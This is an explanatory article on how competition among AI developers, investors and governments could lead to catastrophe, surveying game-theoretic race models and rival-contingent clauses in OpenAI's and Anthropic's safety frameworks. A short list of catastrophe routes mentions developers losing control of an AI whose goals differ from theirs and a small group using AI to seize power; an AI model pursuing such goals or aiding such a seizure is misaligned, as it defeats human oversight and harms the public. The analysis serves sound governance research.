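# How conflicting interests among developers, firms and governments could lead to an AI catastrophe

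## Who are the actors, and how do their interests conflict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their investors and the governments that oversee them want different things from the technology, and pursuing some of those goals makes a disaster more likely. A developer may want to release a system before a competitor does, and a government may want a military lead over a foreign rival. Many of the people involved say they fear where this is heading. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how societies can direct AI development, try to explain how a catastrophe could still result from choices that each made sense to whoever made them.

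An actor is a person, company or government that makes choices about AI in pursuit of its own interests. Researchers disagree on whether AI systems could count as actors too, partly because they disagree on what it takes to have agency, the capacity to act for goals.

### What each actor stands to gain and lose

A handful of companies build the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Their leaders stand to gain revenue, scientific standing and influence over how the technology develops, and a company that falls behind loses much of that influence, however careful it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's summary of one of his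 essays. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

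Amodei's delay is an example of pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Racing means advancing them as fast as possible because a rival might develop them first.

Employees have a stake in their company's success through their careers and often their shares, and they also see its systems before anyone else does. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason, according to the text thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to act alone.

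Staff do not always side with their employers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. A company that refuses such an arrangement loses a customer and may not prevent the uses it objects to.

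Investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of fast growth, and chip makers sell more when developers expand faster, so a slowdown would cost both of them money, along with many other people. In July 2026 Axios reported, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of US wealth depended on those same stocks. Quartz noted that Amodei calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

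Governments want growth and military strength from AI, and protection from its dangers. They are also best placed to impose a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. The US government has both encouraged and restricted AI development. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A year later, Nolan reported, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model because of officials' concerns. Lawmakers within one country also differ. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote a letter calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing one another (New York State Assembly, 2026).

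Rivalry between companies is hard to separate from rivalry between governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on exercises in which participants played out possible futures of AI. In most games, states raced each other through their companies, though in some, companies raced only each other or states raced directly.

The public bears much of the risk but takes no part in companies' decisions about how fast to develop AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The pollster, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a prohibition, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. Americans can at least vote for the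 officials who regulate these companies, while people in most other countries and future generations cannot. The public also has reasons not to want a delay, since people hold AI shares through their pensions and some would benefit from medicines that AI might help to discover.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In the debate over AI, a catastrophe means mass death, human extinction, or a lasting loss of most people's power over their future. Writers set different thresholds for what counts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set theirs at 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) singles out existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. These include permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so an outcome can qualify even if nobody dies.

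Plenty of serious harm falls short of catastrophe. In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the crash to illustrate a wider class of harm, which it calls "societal-scale". Critch and Russell worry that people may not always be able to step in and reverse the damage as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

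### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long divided it into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when someone uses a system for a harmful purpose, such as fraud with a faked video. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, taken by a careless engineer or a malicious user. They proposed adding a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances that make the harmful step likely.

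Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped cause a war that few had wanted. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They also draw a comparison with avalanches, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

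Conflicts of interest belong mainly under this third heading, because replacing one actor would often leave the danger about the same. If a reckless chief executive resigns, the successor faces the same competitors and investors. But such conflicts also make accidents more likely. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Such pressures can also contribute to misuse. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of researchers who publish a model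 because their field rewards publication, after which somebody else uses it to mass-produce misinformation.

That post also warns against treating structural risk as separate from the other two, since one event can have causes of all three kinds. A reader objected in the comments that even "accident" is too kind a word for the Uber case, because the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. The objection is fair. Structural explanations should not obscure the fact that people made the choices, even when pressure made those choices likely.

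### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, their options, and a payoff for each player in every combination of choices, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

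Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing, which they go on to criticise, with the following payoffs. A and B could be two companies or two states, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race. A promise of restraint does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating or the prospect of later retaliation.

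If the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does best to hold back when B holds back, because it gets 5 instead of 4. If B races, A still does best to race. The game now has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and both sides prefer the first. This is called an assurance game, stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same.

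If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint brings A 5*p* on average and racing brings 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) puts mutual restraint at 10, mutual racing at 1, racing alone at 2 and restraint alone at 0. With those payoffs, *p* only has to be above one-ninth, which fits the paper's argument that inspection of a treaty could be far from perfect and still work. Nobody has measured such payoffs, however, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on their own numbers beyond the ordering. The ordering is enough to identify which game the players are in, but not how much trust they need.

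Fear of a shared disaster does not automatically turn the first game into the second. If the payoff in the table for both sides racing fell from 2 to 1, each side would still do best to race, whatever the other did. The dilemma goes away when racing against a *restrained* rival becomes worse than also showing restraint, for instance because the lone racer expects to lose control of its own system.

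Much of the disagreement about AI competition is over whether a competitor gains more by racing while its rivals hold back than by holding back with them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a self-interested state should prefer mutual restraint, because the winner of a race to superintelligence would itself face war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home. According to Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on how bad the players believe a loss of control would be, relative to the prize for winning. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of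 safe practices to the stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do. The same companies may therefore be playing both games at once.

Some people see no dilemma, and the theory can accommodate their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always develop unsafely do better than two who always develop safely, provided nothing goes wrong. Over the whole race, the safe pair can expect 59 points each, and the unsafe pair 68 points each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe development is therefore worse for both only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen for the experiment, but it shows how people can disagree about strategy because they disagree about how likely disaster is.

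### Costs that fall on outsiders

The payoff table leaves out the public. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Buyers who know about bad brakes can refuse the car or pay less for it, but pedestrians have no such choice, so the market alone gives the manufacturer too little reason to protect them.

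In AI, the hazard externality is the risk that a developer's speed imposes on others, which the developer therefore ignores. Suppose a company's haste adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Its executives bear that risk too, but they are only a few of the eight billion people who do, and they may judge it worth taking for the potential reward. AI Safety Fundamentals' introduction to AI governance similarly argues that a developer that cuts corners to deploy first stands to receive all the potential benefits while bearing a small fraction of the added global risk. Lawsuits only partly correct this. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give the worst outcomes too little weight in its decisions.

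Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

Externalities also explain why cooperation between rivals can harm others. A price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, but it benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to avoid one. Two AI developers could likewise agree on a pace of development that suits them both but is too fast for everyone else.

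### Routes from conflict to catastrophe

The literature describes many ways these conflicts could end in catastrophe. Most fall into four types, and a single crisis could combine several.

- Developers neglect safety. To keep up with rivals they cut back on testing and security, and then lose control of a system whose goals differ from theirs.
- Governments go to war. A state that expects a rival's AI to give it decisive military superiority has a motive to attack before the system is ready, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise to refrain from using that superiority later.
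- A small group seizes power. Whoever controls the most capable systems, whether a company, a faction or a state, uses them to dominate everyone else, including its own citizens.
- People gradually lose influence. Companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind, until humans can no longer take the decisions back.

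## Why would developers race towards a danger they all fear?

The payoff tables in the previous section assume each side's gains and losses. Economists and philosophers have built models that derive those gains and losses from more basic facts, such as how far ahead the leader is and who would suffer in a disaster. In these models, developers who understand the danger and follow their own interests still take risks that all of them would rather avoid. The models differ in how large those risks become and in what would make the developers slow down.

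### The leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most of the later ones cite. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

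A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

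*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%, because a laggard that minds losing less will take less risk to win. If enmity stays at 1 but the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

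In this model, the laggard always loses the race, so any disaster comes from the more capable team. But the laggard's willingness to cut corners determines how many corners the leader has to cut. If the model is roughly right, it is bad news that frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### When it is worse to know more

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). A high μ means that differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

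| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If every team is equally careful, a team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds danger whenever the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which is complete safety for the two teams in the top row.

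A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win, because every other team has to be weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if a strong rival is close behind. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so public information adds risk in the top row. In the bottom row, where teams do not much mind losing and gain a lot by cutting precautions, public information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

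In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies can at least compare their released models.

The finding about information also depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-player version of the model. If a small lead settles the race, the result matches that of Armstrong and colleagues. If luck plays a larger part, public information becomes safer than private information, because rivals who are far apart learn this and relax, and close rivals gain little by cutting corners. The paper's example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United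 States hurried to build its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four.

Whether AI companies should tell one another how far along they are depends on how decisive a small lead would be, which nobody has measured.

### The prize and the shared hazard

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, so it cannot show how much competition speeds developers up. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, set out to calculate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan modelled a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

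Each of *N* companies chooses *x*, the share of its computing power that goes into making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A higher *x* shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them had at stake.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. The "value of a month", *V*, is the amount by which *H* falls if the industry takes one month longer. In the main version of the model, *V* is larger when companies move faster. Companies slow down until *V* falls to their "hurdle", the smallest reduction in hazard for which they would accept another month's delay.

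Three more symbols determine the hurdle:

- *r* is the cost of waiting, because money later is worth less than money now. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps a company win the prize of commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.
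- π (pi) is the prize as a share of everything the companies have at stake. Gan sets it at one half. Companies that survive keep the other half whoever wins.

Under a common rule, every company slows down together, so no company's chance of winning the prize changes. Since the rule is also based on the whole hazard, the hurdle is just *r*.

A company deciding alone is in a different position. If it takes a month longer, the industry's hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because the other companies carry on as before. The delay costs it *r*, and also κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from the poorer odds of winning the prize. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as those two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

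*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three companies, the hurdle on the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. The ordinary loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 points. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each company ignores two-thirds of the danger its speed creates. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

Gan's main scenario gives these results:

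| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three companies, but speed does not help to win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Two companies racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
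| **Four or five companies racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Competition for the prize and each company's failure to count all the danger from its own research multiply each other's effects. A company that counts a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. The share of the risk attributed to competition therefore depends on which problem is removed first. Removing competition first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the probability of catastrophe under racing and under a common rule. If companies first had to count all the danger from their own research while still competing, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing competition after that would close only 39% of the original gap.

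The 6% figure depends on capability research nearly stopping. Companies would spend 0.06% of their computing power on it for almost six years, and they would finish only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%. Most of the benefit comes from a delay far longer than Anthropic's six weeks.

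### More companies, open publication and one company holding back

In Gan's model, each new competitor makes the others less willing to wait, because there is one more rival to win the prize from and each company is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard. The hurdle rises from 5% a month with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, by which point the companies put all the computing power they can into research.

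That calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, companies may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, from one company to five.

One company can do little to reduce the risk by itself. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. If the prize is smaller, the rivals may respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

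Companies in the model also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability research immediately. Every company then has every discovery at once, so none can get ahead by hurrying. And each company's research brings everyone's finishing date forward and raises the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so the company has to weigh the full danger against its own gain.

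Publication would work less well in practice than in Gan's model. Companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, which restores part of the contest. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read what the companies publish.

Companies would partly offset a requirement to do more safety research by doing more capability research too. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, each would raise capability research to the remaining 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, to leave the speed of the race as it is.

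### How far to trust the numbers

These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had based them on its own judgment. Gan also assumed the speed of the race, supposing that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, and then looked for the value of κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 points for the contest therefore show how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but they aren't evidence that it is that strong.

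Gan also ran the model with a lower probability of catastrophe at full speed, 25%. A common rule still removes most of the risk, reducing it to 3.8%. The hazard externality matters more in this version. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

The method stops working if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of κ then makes companies choose to spend half their computing power on research. In such a short takeoff, each month near dangerous capability levels is so risky that a company can reduce the danger by getting through those levels quickly. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, companies with a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race as fast as they can.

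The method also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. A month's delay then adds so little safety that impatience and the hazard externality alone push companies past the 50% mark, without any contest. In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although Gan expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates. Companies still race in both cases, but one can't infer the strength of the contest from an assumed speed.

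The most important input may be how much safety researchers learn during a delay. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would set the pace as high as possible. Someone who thinks safety research cannot get far until the dangerous systems exist could accept Gan's algebra and still see little point in waiting.

The companies in Gan's model also choose their speed once and stick to it. But *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when two firms can watch each other and respond over time, a high enough risk can rule out endless racing.

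### Why a bigger disaster might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the severity of a possible disaster is not enough to stop people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the disaster would hit everyone, whoever causes it. AGI is AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Two players can each deploy an AGI, and the one that goes first is the leader. Let *W* be what the AGI is worth if it works, *q* the probability that it works, *I* the cost of building it, and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

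- Leader: *qW* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *q*)*D*

The follower gets nothing if the AGI works and suffers just as much as the leader if it does not. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is therefore *qW* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Leading is better than following whenever *W* is greater than *I*/*q*, however bad the disaster would be.

Deployment is worth the risk to the leader only if *W* is above a separate threshold, (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*, where the leader's expected payoff becomes positive. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because each player would rather go first than second even though going first has a negative expected value.

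Suppose the AGI costs 10 to build, has an even chance of working, and would do 100 worth of harm to each player if it failed. Leading is better than following if the AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 120. If it is worth 100, the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 50, so both try to lead. If the harm were 1,000 instead, the lower threshold would stay at 20 and the upper one would rise to 1,020, so a worse disaster makes the suicide region between them larger.

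Fear of disaster can even speed players up if each thinks it is more careful than its rival. A player that gives its own AGI a 60% chance of working, and its rival's 50%, gains an extra 0.1 × *D* by going first. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the disaster. Tan connects the premium with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have all defended their work partly by pointing to others who might build AGI first.

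But Tan's result depends on comparing deploying first only with letting the rival deploy, which leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example, both players would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than the leader's expected loss of 10. A player that could count on its rival to wait would want to wait as well.

*D* then matters a great deal. Suppose a player is sure it would get there first if it deployed, and thinks its rival will wait with probability *t*. With a disaster cost *D* of 100, the player loses 10 on average by deploying and 50 × (1 − *t*) by waiting, so it should wait if *t* is above 80%. With a disaster cost of 1,000, it should wait if *t* is above 8%. A larger disaster cost therefore sharply reduces how much trust a player needs in order to wait, unless the player is certain that its rival will deploy, in which case it gives no reason to wait.

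Tan acknowledges the assumption. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research organisation, the players can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players before a race begins, and that once it is under way each assumes the other is accelerating. For the same reason, Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not calm the race unless it changed the payoffs, for example because governments imposed new liabilities. That prediction seems too strong, because a warning shot could also persuade each side that the other was now frightened enough to wait.

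The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, works out when mutual restraint is possible. If one side pauses and the other keeps building, the builder has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with a loss of *D*, and otherwise wins a prize worth *W*. Pausing too is better if *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause.

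One reader of the essay objected that the prize may look much bigger to the individuals in charge, since a superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. The author doubted that government officials think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might.

### An industry split among many firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited computing power and money between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of what the paper calls "doom" go up.

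They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from its arrival. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that firms keep racing "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This is the same reasoning as in Tan's suicide region, except that here it leads firms to race at an expected loss only when the industry is crowded enough.

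Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the outcome more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make it safer if there are fewer, because the firms then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A government that restricted AI chips in an industry of two or three companies could therefore increase the risk it was trying to reduce.

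Gan's model supports the point about crowding, even though its companies each bring their own computing power instead of sharing a fixed total. The two models differ more on what one company can do alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, competitors respond only in part, and a company acting alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Making a convincing commitment is difficult in practice, because a company can announce a slower pace more easily than it can prove one.

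Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a firm that would like to be more careful, but would fall behind if it were the only one, has a selfish reason to want rules that apply to everybody. Companies that ask for regulation while spending billions on AI therefore need not be hypocrites or especially public-spirited.

### Where the assumptions might fail

In all of these models, the winner gets something the losers don't. Tan's is the most extreme, since the follower gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such accounts may overestimate the benefits of racing, and they question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. The size of the prize strongly affects the results. If a head start counted for half as much in Gan's model, companies would put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. In the earlier example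 of Tan's model, with a disaster cost of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 45% of the AGI's value.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the prize is the difference between winning and seeing a rival win, so it shrinks if the rivals want similar things. Two American companies that would use a safe AGI in much the same way have less to fear from each other than two hostile states do. But racers act on their beliefs about the prize, which may be extreme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats AI companies as broadly rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's fate. Good evidence that a lead in AI does not last would slow them down only if it convinced them.

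The models also assume that a disaster strikes everyone. If it hurt only the developer that caused it, *D* would appear only in the leader's payoff and would deter the leader. Tan proposes to create such a deterrent artificially, by making a developer deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without a safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as both players together would want, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that the disaster would cause each of them. Tan accepts that nobody could pay a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller one would still help and could work well for disasters that people survive.

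Most of the models may be optimistic in assuming that the losers drop out, so that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, since each side's own precautions then protect it less. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this added risk could instead discourage racing. If two AI projects are more dangerous than one, and the chance of disaster is high enough, a country could make itself safer by staying out even while its rival goes ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because its states can choose how careful to be but cannot leave the race.

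"Everyone" usually means everyone in the race. The common rule in Gan's model sets the pace that best serves the companies' profits and survival. It leaves out the public, including customers who would like better AI sooner, so the 69 months are not an estimate of the best pace for society.

Finally, all the models include a trade-off between speed and safety, but in practice the same work often serves both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product, and concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers soon notice if a model keeps giving wrong answers, but they can't tell whether its developer rushed those tests.

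## Has competition weakened safety inside AI companies?

The models in the previous section predict that developers take fewer precautions when rivals are close behind. If they are right, competition should affect what AI companies promise, how they test their systems and what their employees complain about. It has clearly affected the promises, because some of them explicitly mention rivals. Its effect on conduct is harder to establish, because a company that grows very fast may be careless even without rivals.

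### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will put in place before releasing a model with those abilities. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

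OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The framework then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

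Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly. Finally, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it.

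Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that the changes divided safety experts. The exception for rivals does loosen OpenAI's rules, but the old and new risk limits are hard to compare. OpenAI used to rate a model's risk with its safeguards switched on, and now rates the model's abilities first and judges the safeguards separately.

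In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. By thezvi's account, Anthropic argued that sticking blindly to that principle would not make the world safer while competitors pressed on.

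Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This claim has some support. According to Anthropic's log of changes, in April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps recommendations for the whole industry separate from the company's own plans and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

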